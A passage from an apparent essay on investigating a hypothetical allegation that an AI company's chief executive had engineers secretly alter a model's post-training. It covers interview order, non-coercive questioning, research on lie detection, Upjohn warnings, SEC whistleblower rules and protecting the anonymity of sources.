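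One way to keep interviewees from coordinating their answers is to interview them at the same time. In a hypothetical case in Journal of Accountancy's *Forensic interviews* (2015), investigators question three accounting clerks simultaneously in separate offices for this reason. Doing this with a post-training team takes many more interviewers, some of whom have to understand post-training. It also loses one of the main benefits of going slowly, which is that investigators can use earlier interviews to improve later ones. In the same hypothetical, they review the day's interviews each evening and rewrite the questions for the next ones.

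Wells recommends interviewing suspects unannounced, so that they have no time to prepare a story. But most of the 12 engineers are probably just witnesses, and an honest witness benefits from time to check a calendar or call a lawyer. Wells would also keep the stated purpose vague, such as "some questions about the company's accounting procedures". This is risky with engineers who haven't decided whether to trust the interviewer. A truthful explanation that names no suspect would be safer, such as that some directors are reviewing changes made to post-training between certain dates.

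Former employees can be good people to interview first because they may no longer have a reason to support people at the company and, as the Journal of Accountancy suggests, may be more candid. The chief executive no longer controls their careers, though some may still own shares. But the committee cannot order them to talk, and some may have left with a grudge. They may also soon tell their old colleagues about the interview.

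The boldest remedy is to interview the chief executive early. IACRC considers this useful when the subject already knows about the investigation. An early interview commits the chief executive to an account before they know what the engineers have said or which logs survive. But the investigators still know very little at that point, and the chief executive may refuse a second interview. Investigators should not try for a confession at this stage. IACRC warns that an investigator who tries and fails learns nothing and risks revealing the evidence through the questions.

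### A ten-day schedule for the 12 engineers

Investigators can combine these remedies with the standard order by quickly taking a short first account from everyone and a longer one later. Suppose the independent directors have formed a special committee, and its lawyers have taken over from the auditor. The team has two log custodians, three data staff, two designers of graders, two evaluators, the author of the behaviour specification, the person who launches training runs and the team lead.

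| Working day | Who the investigators interview | What they are trying to get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two log custodians, separately | A full copy of the logs, an end to automatic deletion, and the names of anyone who asked to delete or bypass them |
| 2 | Two former members of the team | How the team really worked, and which projects and records to look at |
| 3 | The other ten engineers, five at a time, and the chief executive and their assistant | A short account from each, before they can compare |
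| 4–5 | Nobody | A timeline that sets the accounts against the logs |
| 6 | The evaluators and the author of the specification | Odd results, cancelled tests and unwritten rules |
| 7 | The data staff and the designers of graders | Who requested the suspicious work, and what reason they gave |
| 8 | The person who launches runs and the team lead | Where the instruction came from |
| 9 | Whoever approved the release, and anyone newly named | Who outside the team knew |
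| 10 | The chief executive again | A full account, and then a response to the evidence |

The custodians go first because they control the evidence that expires soonest. But one of them could have helped the chief executive get around the logging, so the outside specialists should take the copy before anyone questions them, and the investigators should check each custodian's account against the other's. If either custodian seems likely to call the chief executive, the committee should bring the Day 3 interviews forward.

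On day 3, the investigators reverse the usual order. At nine o'clock, five pairs of interviewers each interview one of the five people who would gain most from comparing stories: the team lead, the person who launches runs and the three data staff. At the same time, a sixth pair interviews the chief executive and a seventh interviews the assistant. Sequence Inc. (2026), a forensic accounting firm, notes that an investigator can interview people who work closely with a suspect, such as a personal assistant, well before the inquiry nears its end, because they can explain procedures and point to documents. The remaining five engineers are interviewed at a quarter to eleven. Some of them will have heard something by then, so the investigators should ask each of them whom they have talked to that morning.

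Each interview on Day 3 lasts about 90 minutes. From Day 6, the investigators return to the standard order, starting with the people least likely to be involved and ending with the most likely. They then have time to learn from one interview before the next. Interviewing everyone also makes it less obvious who first spoke to the auditor.

This schedule needs 14 interviewers on one morning, and a committee might struggle to find seven who know both how models are trained and how to question a witness. It could also do lasting harm if the allegation is false, since much of the company would know by lunchtime on Day 3 that somebody suspects the chief executive. The committee should therefore decide at the end of Day 2 whether to continue. If the logs already point to an innocent explanation, it could stop after interviewing only four people.

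### One engineer's interview

British police developed the PEACE interview framework, which suits an engineer who might be a witness, a participant or neither. *Turning research into practice in investigative interviewing*, from the British security research centre CREST, lists the framework's stages as planning and preparation; engage and explain; account, clarification and challenge; closing; and evaluation. The aim is a full and accurate account, so the interviewer does not have to decide beforehand whether the engineer is guilty.

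The engineer in the earlier example wrote 400 sample conversations for the "executive tone" ticket. By Day 7 the investigators have the ticket, the log of the training run that used the conversations, and a chat message in which the team lead asked the engineer to leave the work out of an update for the board. A lawyer leads the interview, and a machine-learning specialist takes notes and asks technical follow-ups.

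The lawyer explains who the interviewers work for, what they are investigating and how they will record the conversation. Then the lawyer asks the engineer to describe everything they worked on that month, in whatever order they remember it. The engineer spends ten minutes on an unrelated problem with duplicated data, and the lawyer does not interrupt. A question such as "When did you start on the loyalty data?" would introduce the term "loyalty data", which the engineer might never have used, and suggest what the work was for.

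If the engineer remembers little, the lawyer can use techniques from the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed to help witnesses remember. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the original setting, mention details that seem trivial and go through the events in a different order. An engineer who has forgotten the date of a request may remember that it arrived while a colleague was on leave, and the investigators can then look up the dates of the leave.

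The interviewer then asks specific questions. Who opened the ticket? What did they say it was for? Did anyone ask for similar conversations about the heads of other companies? Did anyone ask you to handle this work differently from the rest? IACRC advises politely asking witnesses how they know what they say. The engineer might say that "everyone knew" the request came from the chief executive and then, when asked how they knew, explain that one colleague said so at lunch.

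The lawyer produces documents only after this, starting with the ticket, which the engineer already knows about, and ending with the team lead's message. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering*, known as the Méndez Principles, warn that if evidence is shown too early, later answers may reflect what the interviewee has just learned instead of what they remember. If the engineer has already described the team lead's request, the message confirms the account. If the engineer has said that nobody asked for special treatment, the lawyer shows the message and asks for an explanation. The engineer could easily have forgotten one line of chat, but forgetting a two-hour meeting on the subject would be harder to explain.

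Engineers need their files to get technical details right, and few could recite a data set's version number from memory. Once the engineer has given an open account and answered the specific questions, the interviewers should let them look up whatever they want.

At the end, the lawyer summarises the account, invites corrections, and asks who else might know something and which records the investigators have missed. Afterwards the two interviewers write down any unanswered questions and record what the engineer said separately from their own impressions. All this takes practice. The Police Chief's *Bringing PEACE* (2017) cites a three-year study, published in 2001, which concluded that a one-week course for police interviewers covered too much.

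### Accusatory methods

Wells's article in the Journal of Accountancy describes a very different interview for a suspect who seems guilty. The interviewer states the accusation as a fact, cuts off denials, and shows the suspect documents one at a time to increase stress. The interviewer then offers a morally acceptable excuse, such as money trouble or unfair treatment by the company, and asks a question with two possible answers, either of which would be an admission. Wells wrote that about a third of culprits confess as soon as the interviewer accuses them.

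This method could produce false evidence from the engineer who wrote the 400 conversations. If the interviewer asked, "Did you do this to hurt the board, or because the chief executive told you to?", a frightened engineer who had never heard from the chief executive would probably choose the second answer. The investigators would then have created the most important evidence in the case themselves.

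The Méndez Principles, which a committee of experts adopted in 2021, reject such methods. They cite research, including a 2014 meta-analysis by Meissner and colleagues, as showing that presenting false evidence, playing down the consequences of confessing or offering moral excuses produces incorrect information and more false confessions. Accusatory methods also don't seem better at getting true confessions. *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions* cites three studies from 2013 in which humane approaches, such as building rapport, elicited confessions more effectively.

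Much of this research concerns police suspects, some of them in custody, who are under more pressure than an engineer in a meeting room. In 2022 the UN General Assembly encouraged states to use the Principles, and it referred to them again in December 2025, according to the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Shifting Mindsets, Transforming Practice* (2026). The Principles apply to police, intelligence officers and others acting in an official capacity, so they do not bind a private law firm. The reasoning still seems to carry over, because the engineer could lose a job and a career by giving the wrong answer. *Understanding and Preventing False Confessions*, an article for fraud examiners, warns that false confessions lead to wrongful dismissals as well as wrongful convictions.

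Fraud Conference News' *Interviewing the Fraudster* reports on a 2021 talk in which Jonathan Davison described how fraud examiners had moved away from an interrogative approach.

The Méndez Principles also forbid interviewers from deceiving people with lies or partial truths. They allow an interviewer to wait before disclosing evidence, within the limits of national law. The lawyer in the example can therefore hold back the team lead's message until the end, but cannot pretend to have a second message.

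### Can interviewers tell who is lying?

Fraud examiners have often relied on demeanour. *Forensic interviews* lists hesitation, avoiding eye contact and touching the face among possible signs of deception, although it cautions that people react to stress differently. Research gives little support for any of these signs. Hartwig's *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005) reviews a meta-analysis of 158 possible cues across 120 samples of participants, which found few reliable cues, and even those had little predictive value. Liars did tend to be tenser and to speak at a higher pitch, but an honest engineer describing misconduct by the chief executive would probably be tense too.

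*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

Suppose that two of the 12 engineers lie and the interviewers do as well as the people in these studies. They would correctly suspect about one of the two liars and wrongly suspect about four of the ten honest engineers. An interviewer is only about 1.2 times as likely to suspect someone who is lying as someone who is not (47% divided by 39%). If two independent witnesses had already raised the probability that the allegation is true to 46%, as in the earlier example, an interviewer's impression that the chief executive's denial was false should raise it to about 50%.

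Experienced interviewers do not appear to be better at detecting lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) analysed 108 studies with 16,537 subjects and found that neither confidence nor experience was significantly related to accuracy. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people.

The 54% average also depends on the mix of lies and truths in the experiments, which almost always used equal numbers of each. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, examines this design and people's bias towards believing what they hear. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, accuracy would be 61% if everyone told the truth and 47% if everyone lied. An investigator does not know the mix in advance, so the average is a poor guide to how many mistakes to expect when interviewing a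 real team.

Interviewers can detect lies better by comparing what people say with evidence the interviewees do not know about. A guilty person who denies everything will often contradict that evidence, while an innocent person tends to be forthcoming and so contradicts it less, as *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains. If the interviewer shows the evidence at the start, a guilty person can make up a story that fits it.

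Hartwig tested this in a series of experiments in Sweden. In one, 30 experienced police officers questioned mock suspects however they liked and judged correctly whether they were lying 56.7% of the time. In another, 116 people watched interviews with 58 mock suspects. Those who saw the interviewer disclose the evidence late were right 61.7% of the time, against 42.9% for those who saw early disclosure. The effect was largest when the interviewers were trained. In that experiment, 82 police trainees each questioned one mock suspect. Those who had learned to use the evidence strategically were right 85.4% of the time, against 56.1% for the others.

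That last experiment was small. If the two groups were equal in size, the trained group made 35 correct judgments out of 41 and the other group made 23 out of 41, and the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points. Besides disclosing the evidence late, the trained group planned their questions around it, which may be why they did so much better than the people who only watched late disclosure.

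### From laboratory suspects to expert witnesses

Most research on lie detection uses college students who lie or tell the truth in a laboratory, but the discouraging results probably apply to engineers too. According to *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011), accuracy does not vary greatly between settings, and individuals barely differ in their ability to detect deception. There is no particular reason to think that lawyers would detect engineers' lies better than police officers detect suspects' lies.

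The 85% figure is less likely to hold for engineers. The technique depends on evidence that the interviewee does not expect, but an engineer who launches training runs knows what a job log records. A dishonest engineer could design a story to fit the logs without seeing the investigators' copy. Honest engineers would also contradict the evidence more often than honest mock suspects, because they are describing routine work from months ago and may confuse one run with another. Suppose 60% of liars contradict a log. If 10% of honest people also contradict it, liars are six times as likely to do so, but if 30% of honest engineers misremember the same detail, liars are only twice as likely to contradict the log.

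Memory research has a similar gap. The Méndez Principles justify open questions and uninterrupted recall partly with a 2010 meta-analysis of 25 years of research on the cognitive interview. An engineer trying to separate one batch of training data from dozens of similar ones has a different problem from an eyewitness recalling a single robbery. Asking the engineer about unusual moments, such as a skipped review or a call from somebody senior, should help more than asking about files.

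The same applies to choosing which evidence to hold back. An interviewer learns little from an engineer who gives the wrong version number, but more from one who denies a meeting that appears in two calendars. Holding back evidence may work best with the chief executive, who probably knows much less than the engineers about what the logs and agent transcripts preserve.

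## Whom does the interviewer work for, and what must the engineer be told?

Before asking about the "executive tone" ticket, the lawyer has to tell the engineer who the client is. Otherwise, the engineer could easily assume that a friendly lawyer is there to help them, and say things that only their own lawyer should hear. American lawyers guard against this with the Upjohn warning, named after a Supreme Court case involving payments to foreign officials.

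### The Upjohn case

In January 1976, independent accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, an American drug maker, had paid foreign officials to win government business. They told Upjohn's general counsel, who consulted outside lawyers and the chairman. The company sent all its foreign managers a questionnaire signed by the chairman, and its lawyers interviewed those managers and about 33 other people. Upjohn then reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The tax authorities demanded the completed questionnaires and the lawyers' interview notes, but Upjohn refused, claiming attorney-client privilege.

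A federal appeals court applied the "control group" test, under which privilege covered only what the company's lawyers heard from the senior people who would act on their advice. The judges feared that a broader privilege would encourage top managers to ignore unpleasant facts. The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). It reasoned that junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often have the information its lawyers need. In the hypothetical, the control group test would have protected the chief executive's interview but left those of most or all of the 12 engineers unprotected.

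The Court declined to set a general rule. It held that privilege covered the Upjohn interviews because employees had spoken to the company's lawyers at the direction of their superiors, about matters within their duties, knowing that the company wanted legal advice. It did not decide whether privilege covered the interviews with the seven former employees among the 86 people interviewed. That open question matters to a special committee that plans to start with former team members.

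The tax authorities could still question the employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. The Court required the government to show a far stronger need for the lawyers' interview notes than it had shown, because notes of a conversation also reveal what the lawyer thought important.

### What each part of the warning means

The *Upjohn* decision does not itself require a warning. According to the ABA WCCC Working Group's *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), a report by American Bar Association lawyers, the practice of giving one grew because companies under investigation began waiving privilege and disclosing interviews to the government in return for leniency. An employee who could show that the company's lawyer had also represented them might be able to block the disclosure. The working group drafted a model warning to prevent such disputes.

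The lawyer first says that they represent only the company. This means they have no duty to steer the engineer who wrote the 400 sample conversations away from a damaging answer. If the engineer asks, "Do I need a lawyer?", the interviewer should reply that they cannot advise on that, but that the engineer has the right to one.

The lawyer then explains that the interview is meant to gather facts so that the company can get legal advice. This explanation supports the company's claim to privilege, but legal advice may not be the only purpose. The Justice Department had begun to require companies seeking credit for cooperation to hand over all relevant facts about the individuals involved when Bloomberg Law's *Keep This Between Us—and the Government* (2016) asked whether lawyers should also mention that they are collecting facts for prosecutors. It concluded that they usually need not.

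Most importantly for the engineer, the company can waive its privilege without telling them. If the engineer says, "I knew the board wasn't supposed to hear about it", the company can pass that sentence to prosecutors and the engineer cannot stop it. They might first learn of the disclosure when an investigator reads the sentence back to them. A sample warning in the Association of Corporate Counsel's library (ACC, 2023) has the lawyer promise to try to tell the employee about a waiver, but the company has no obligation to do so.

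Companies may now have less time to decide whether to waive privilege. Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reports that new Justice Department cash rewards for tips about criminal fraud could push companies to rush their investigations and report suspected misconduct before a whistleblower does.

The lawyer also asks the engineer not to discuss the conversation with anyone except their own lawyer, though the engineer may still discuss the underlying events. They could tell a regulator that the team lead asked them to leave the work out of an update for the board, but not that the company's lawyer had asked about it. Engineers will find this line harder to draw than most witnesses do, because the facts they know may include trade secrets about how the company trains its models. The working group suggests telling people with this problem to get legal advice.

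Two further points are optional in the model but important in practice. The interviewer can warn that government agencies might treat a false statement to the company's lawyer as a crime, so an engineer who slightly distorts an answer to protect a colleague could be taking a bigger risk than they realise. The interviewer can also say whether the company pays for employees' own lawyers.

Finally, the lawyer asks whether the engineer has any questions and is willing to proceed. Lawyers sometimes call all this a "corporate Miranda warning", after the warning American police give to suspects in custody. The nickname is misleading because, according to ACC, an employee who never received the warning has little or no recourse if a court finds that the privilege belonged to the company.

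### When the warning is unclear

In a 2001 investigation at AOL, the internet company, lawyers told three employees that they represented AOL, which owned the attorney-client privilege and could waive it. The lawyers added that they could also represent the employees as long as no conflict of interest appeared. When one employee asked whether he needed his own lawyer, an investigating lawyer said he did not recommend it.

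In 2004, a grand jury demanded the records of these interviews. AOL agreed to hand them over, but the employees objected that the lawyers had also represented them. The Fourth Circuit rejected their objection in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2005), often known as *Under Seal*. It held that "we can represent you" was different from "we do represent you". The employees had neither asked for nor received personal legal advice, and they knew that AOL could disclose what they said. Even a sincere belief that the lawyers represented them would not have been enough unless it was also reasonable.

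The court still criticised the "watered-down" warnings. If the lawyers had taken on the employees as clients, they could not have waived the employees' privilege for AOL's benefit. They would have had to stop representing anyone and keep everyone's confidences. AOL would have lost its investigators and its control over the interviews.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Ruehle* (2009) concerned a much more senior witness, William Ruehle, who was chief financial officer of Broadcom, a chip company suspected of backdating stock options. Two lawyers from Irell & Manella, which had also represented him personally in other matters, interviewed him in June 2006. The lawyers later testified that they had given an Upjohn warning, but they had no notes of it, and Ruehle did not remember one. The trial judge, who appeared to believe Ruehle, barred prosecutors from using the statements and referred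 the firm to the state bar for possible discipline.

The appeals court reversed the ban. It accepted that Irell had represented Ruehle as well as Broadcom, but found that he had not spoken in confidence, because he knew that Irell would pass the facts to Broadcom's outside auditors. This defeated his claim to privilege, even though he had not expected prosecutors to get the same information. The trial judge dismissed the charges against Ruehle later that year for other reasons.

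An ordinary engineer might have a better chance than Ruehle of keeping their statements out of court, because Ruehle had helped plan the review and attended meetings about what to disclose. But the engineer would still have to prove that the lawyer represented them and that they spoke in confidence. Even if the interviewer got into trouble for a mistake, the engineer's statements could still be used in court.

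Even a technically correct answer about whom a lawyer represents can mislead a witness. Eglash, Greenberg and Levenson (2010), in *Avoiding The Perils and Pitfalls of Internal Corporate Investigations*, describe an SEC deposition of Laura Pendergest-Holt, the chief investment officer of Stanford Financial. According to her later malpractice complaint against the company's lawyer, when the SEC asked whether he represented her, he replied that he did "insofar as she is an officer or director" of an affiliated company. A lawyer might understand this to exclude her personal interests, but a frightened witness would probably hear only that he represented her. She later moved to withdraw the claim while keeping the right to refile it.

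### Who is "the company" when its executives are suspected?

An engineer learns little from even a clear warning that the lawyer represents the company if the chief executive runs it. A company's officers and directors normally decide whether to waive its privilege. A chief executive with that power could read the engineers' interviews and try to give prosecutors only those that made an engineer look responsible, although a court might then order the company to produce the rest.

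Broadcom's review had this weakness. Irell reported to the board's audit committee, but the company chose not to have a panel of independent directors oversee the work. Ruehle received regular updates on an inquiry into practices he was partly responsible for. An Irell partner had told the audit committee that any question about management's integrity would require a special committee with its own independent lawyers. In the hypothetical, management's integrity is in question from the start.

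A special committee therefore retains separate counsel, so that the lawyer who hears the engineer's account owes no duty to management. The board should resolve that the committee alone decides who sees the interview notes and whether to waive privilege over them, and should specify who keeps the files after the committee finishes. Otherwise the notes could pass to whoever is then running the company, who might still be the chief executive under suspicion. A chief executive who also sits on the board may claim a director's right to see legal advice given to the company, so it is safer to settle access to the notes before the first interview.

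The committee should also send the engineers a letter explaining its authority. Upjohn's employees knew that their chairman had ordered the inquiry, and the Supreme Court relied on this when it found the interviews privileged. Engineers who normally take orders from the chief executive need to know that the board has authorised somebody else to question them.

Instead of saying "the company," the lawyer can then name the client: "I represent a committee of independent directors. I do not represent the chief executive, any other manager, or you. The committee decides who sees what you tell me and may give it to the government without asking you." The engineer should still ask whether anyone can change that arrangement later.

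| Who asks the questions | Their client | Who can release the engineer's account |
|---|---|---|
| The company's legal department or usual law firm | The company, normally acting through management | Management, possibly including the suspect |
| Counsel to a special committee | The committee | The committee, if the board gave it that power |
| An external auditor | Usually the company, as a paying customer | The auditor, within the contract, or a court that orders it |
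| A prosecutor or regulator | The government | The agency, within its own secrecy rules |
| The engineer's own lawyer | The engineer | The engineer |

### What an external auditor should say

An external auditor who gave the standard warning would mislead the engineer, because the auditor is usually not the company's lawyer and is not gathering facts for legal advice, so privilege probably does not cover the conversation. Ruehle lost his privilege claim because he expected his statements to be passed to outside auditors. Even where privilege applies, it has limits, especially across borders. German prosecutors, for example, seized interview files from Volkswagen's lawyers.

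An auditor could instead say something like this:

> I work for an outside auditor. The company pays us, and our contract lets it see our final report. I am not your lawyer or the company's lawyer, so legal privilege probably does not protect this conversation. I will take notes. Two of my colleagues will read them, and we will report what we find to two independent directors, whose names I can give you. We will not give your name to anyone else at the company unless you agree or the law requires it. People may still guess that you talked to us. A court or a government agency could order us to hand over my notes, including your name. I may not be able to prevent that, but I will tell you if it happens, unless the law forbids it. I cannot give you legal advice or protect your job. You can talk to a lawyer before we start. You can also report what you know to a government agency, whether or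 not you talk to me. You can skip a question or stop at any time, but I do not know how the company would react.

The auditor must make sure all this is true before saying it. An auditor who must involve the company before talking to unapproved staff, as in OpenAI's pilot, could not promise to tell only two directors. That auditor should explain the restriction before the engineer says anything sensitive. An auditor without the money to fight a subpoena should not promise to fight one.

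If the committee's lawyers hire the auditor to help them understand the evidence, privilege may then cover the auditor's work, and the lawyers should give their own warning. An auditor who has been interviewing people independently should tell them about the change, since an engineer who agreed to talk to an independent auditor may not want to talk to one working for the committee's lawyers.

### Refusing to answer

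The engineer can say no when the lawyer asks whether they are willing to proceed, but most companies' policies allow discipline for refusing to cooperate with an internal investigation. The working group notes that this can include dismissal. ACC's sample warning includes both a threat of discipline and a promise not to retaliate against employees who cooperate and tell the truth.

In the United States, the constitutional right against self-incrimination restrains the government and does not generally stop a private employer from dismissing someone who stays silent. An engineer might have grounds to claim this right if prosecutors were in effect directing the company's interviews, but not if the committee were acting on its own. If an engineer who may have broken the law answers truthfully, the committee may give the answers to prosecutors. If they refuse to answer, they may lose their job,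 and if they lie, they may commit a crime.

Most of the 12 engineers are probably not in this position. Writing sample conversations for an ordinary-looking ticket is unlikely to be a crime, and an engineer who did only that might benefit from explaining it early. The engineer who heard the chief executive give the order and helped to hide it has more to lose. A lawyer could advise that engineer to seek immunity from prosecutors before giving the committee an account that it might pass on.

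Engineers cannot easily make this judgement without legal advice, and few will want to pay for it themselves. AOL offered to pay for a lawyer for one of its employees. ACC's sample warning, however, says that the company cannot help with the cost, although a footnote allows for exceptions. The working group suggests that companies consider hiring separate counsel for employees even when no conflict is apparent. One arrangement is pool counsel, in which a single lawyer or firm represents a group of witnesses.

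Pool counsel would suit the six engineers in the earlier example who know nothing about the change. It would be much less suitable for the engineer who heard the order, because the best advice for that engineer might be to give evidence against a colleague whom the same lawyer represents, and the lawyer could not loyally advise both.

The committee should also let engineers choose their own lawyers, pay the bills from a budget that management does not control, and agree in writing that paying gives the company no right to information. If the chief executive's legal department instead picked one firm for all 12 engineers, and that firm agreed to share information with the chief executive's own lawyers under a joint defence arrangement, the chief executive could learn what the engineers plan to say before the committee hears it. Letting engineers choose would be expensive, and some would follow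 their lawyers' advice and say less. The committee would still be better off with a careful account than with one from an engineer who later claims to have been misled.

### Gag statements and Rule 21F-17

A company can use an investigator's legitimate request for silence to keep employees from going to the government. The SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015) announced the agency's first case over this practice, against the engineering firm KBR.

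In some internal investigations, including some into possible securities violations, KBR required witnesses to sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC found that the statement broke Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the charges. It also amended the statement to say that employees could report possible violations to federal agencies without approval or fear of retaliation.

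The SEC acted because KBR's wording could discourage employees from reporting to it, though it knew of no case in which KBR had actually stopped someone from doing so. The wording also went further than an ordinary Upjohn warning because, as Bloomberg Law pointed out, it forbade witnesses to discuss the subject matter of the interview, not just the conversation with the lawyer.

Some lawyers still use wording much like KBR's. The affidavit that accompanies ACC's 2023 sample warning has the employee agree not to disclose "any information I know or provide" without the company's written consent, with no exception for government agencies. In an investigation of possible securities violations, this wording looks at least as risky as what KBR did. An engineer who signed it might reasonably believe they could not tell the SEC what was in the training data. ACC does advise companies to have outside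 lawyers review the form.

Labour law also limits when a company can ask employees to keep an investigation confidential. According to Bloomberg Law, a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Hyundai America Shipping could not require employees to stay silent in all its investigations. The company needed a business justification that outweighed employees' right to discuss their working conditions. The special committee should record its reasons for requesting confidentiality, limit the request to what people say in the interviews, and tell every engineer that they remain free to contact the authorities.

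The SEC has since applied Rule 21F-17 well beyond interviews. PLI's *A Continuing Enforcement Priority?* (2026) lists J.P. Morgan Securities, CBRE and Brink's among the companies the SEC has charged. Troutman describes a September 2024 order against three investment advisers over release agreements they asked customers to sign in connection with payments for losses.

In the most recent prominent case, *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), the SEC found that about 148 departing employees had signed exit agreements giving up their right to whistleblower awards in return for severance. The agreements expressly allowed them to take part in government investigations, but the SEC found that giving up the money was itself an impediment. It again knew of nobody who had stayed silent as a result. Foot Locker had started to remove the clause before the SEC contacted it, and Pillsbury (2026) noted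 that the case involved no apparent fraud or harm to investors.

Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) treats the case as a sign of continuity. The case was the first such action under the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, after a significant number under his predecessor, Gary Gensler, so enforcement seems to have continued at a slower pace. The penalties are small. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The total is about 0.04% of the $343 million in civil penalties that the SEC obtained in the fiscal year ending in September (SEC, 2026).

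Such a sum would barely affect a large AI company, though the publicity might matter more. The rule also protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It could help an engineer who suspects that the company misled investors about its model. It would not cover a conversation with an outside auditor, or a report to another agency about a change that was dangerous but broke no securities law.

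### Does the warning silence witnesses or treat them fairly?

The lawyers who recommend the warning accept that it can discourage people from talking. The working group cautions that asking an employee to sign a written version can have a "chilling effect", and that giving every new employee a written warning could make employees less candid in general. Eglash and colleagues add that an interviewer who overemphasizes a possible conflict with the company may discourage cooperation.

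The Supreme Court extended privilege to junior employees' interviews partly so that companies could get candid information from them. But an engineer who fully understands from the warning that they do not own the privilege has a good reason to say less.

The fairness argument for the warning is that the engineer has more at stake than the company's lawyer and usually knows much less about the rules. Without the warning, engineers may give evidence against themselves because they misunderstand whom the lawyer works for. Eglash and colleagues expect most employees to keep cooperating after they hear it, as criminal suspects readily do after a Miranda warning. They give no figures, and the comparison is not entirely reassuring, since suspects may talk because they haven't understood the warning, and employees because they would otherwise be fired.

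Bloomberg Law takes a narrower view of the warning, describing it primarily as a way to preserve the company's privilege and avoid ethical conflicts. It argues that the lawyer must be truthful but usually need not tell an employee every purpose of the interview. That may correctly describe the lawyer's duty to the client, but it is poor advice for a committee that needs junior engineers to give evidence against the person who runs the company. The committee plans to question most of them twice, and an engineer who feels tricked on Day 3 may tell the rest of the team and then say nothing on Day 7.

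A vague warning can also harm the committee more than a clear one. The committee may lose a few days if a clear warning leads one of the 12 engineers to hire a lawyer. But if a vague warning creates a personal attorney-client relationship between an engineer and the committee's lawyers, the committee may lose those lawyers and the right to use the interview.

The committee can do more to encourage engineers to talk by protecting them than by softening the warning. An engineer who hears that the chief executive cannot see the notes, and that the committee will pay for an independent lawyer, has less to fear from the rest of the warning. If the committee has already decided to give the interviews to prosecutors, its lawyer should say "we expect to share this with the government" instead of "we may". Some engineers would then refuse to talk until they had a lawyer, which would be the right decision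 for those with the most to lose.

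## Can an engineer who talks stay anonymous?

A committee can keep its notes from the chief executive and still reveal who talked through the questions investigators ask and the findings they report. The chief executive could identify the engineer who wrote the 400 sample conversations this way, even if that engineer spoke confidentially. In a team of 12, an engineer who reveals something important usually cannot count on staying anonymous.

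### How a source gets found out

Someone may see the engineer meet the investigator. A shared calendar, a meeting-room booking or an unexplained two-hour absence can also reveal the meeting.

An engineer can also leave traces on company systems. If they open the "executive tone" ticket for the first time in five months and the committee asks about it the next morning, the access log makes them the obvious suspect for the tip. Psst, a nonprofit that gives tech workers free legal advice, tells them to contact it from a personal computer or phone. This hides the message but not an earlier search for evidence. The engineer is safer telling the investigators where a record is and letting them collect it as part of a full copy of the logs.

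An engineer who reveals a fact that few people knew is the hardest to protect. Suppose six people knew that the team lead wanted the work left out of an update for the board. If the committee's report mentions this, the chief executive can infer that one of the six talked. The chief executive may then rule out two of them, because one is a close ally and the other learned of the request only after the committee had asked about it. To the chief executive, each of the remaining four now has a one-in-four chance of being the source.

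That figure assumes a single source and four engineers who look equally likely. An engineer who had already complained about the work might seem twice as likely as each of the others, which would raise the probability for that engineer to 40%. Further details can narrow the group. If only two of the four also knew about a cancelled test, a report that attributes both facts to the same witness leaves two suspects.

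Interviewing 60 staff would hide whom the investigators questioned, but only six people knew about the request, so the chance of guessing who talked would still be one in four.

A chief executive may dismiss suspects without knowing which one talked. Elon Musk wrote of leakers, "If in doubt, they are out," in a post quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review. An executive who applied this rule to the post-training team could dismiss all four suspects, including the three who had said nothing.

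### What investigators can do

Investigators can interview everyone on the team for the same length of time. If the engineer who wrote the 400 conversations needs three hours and the other 11 need 40 minutes each, the difference shows who had something to say. Keeping all 12 for three hours would hide this, but would add about 26 hours of interviews. The extra time is probably worthwhile for a small team, but it protects the engineer only from colleagues who notice how long each interview lasts.

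Off-site meetings are most useful before the investigation becomes known, because any contact with an investigator looks suspicious then. The engineer should go on their own time and not book travel through the company. Once the committee has openly interviewed the whole team, a secret second meeting may be riskier than an ordinary one in the office.

The committee could also report only what two sources or a document support. A document protects the engineer much better than a second source does. If the committee can cite a log entry that it would have found anyway, the chief executive cannot tell whether anybody pointed it out. A second witness makes the finding more reliable but also makes both witnesses easier to identify. If four people could have described the board update, the chance that any given one of them did is one in four when the report mentions one witness, and one in two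 when it mentions two.

Delay can help because more people learn the facts over time. If 20 people know about the request by June and the chief executive can still rule out only two, each of the others has a one in 18 chance of being the source, as far as the chief executive can tell. Meanwhile, customers keep using the altered model and the chief executive keeps running the company.

Investigators can make an engineer harder to identify by paraphrasing what the engineer told them. "Staff left some post-training work out of board updates" could have come from many more people than "the team lead asked an engineer on 3 March to leave out the ticket". The investigators should also remove distinctive phrases that colleagues would recognise. Their questions need the same care. If they ask the team lead about only one chat message, the team lead will know which conversation interests them. Asking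 about ten messages, most of them routine, would reveal less.

All these measures work better if the investigators know how many people could have revealed each fact. They can find out by asking every witness, "Who else knows this?" The committee could then decide not to use a fact outside the investigation unless, say, at least ten people knew it or a document shows it.

An engineer cannot stay anonymous if the chief executive gave them an order in private and the findings describe that conversation, because no one else heard it. The lawyer should tell the engineer this before asking about the conversation.

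### Garbled surveys

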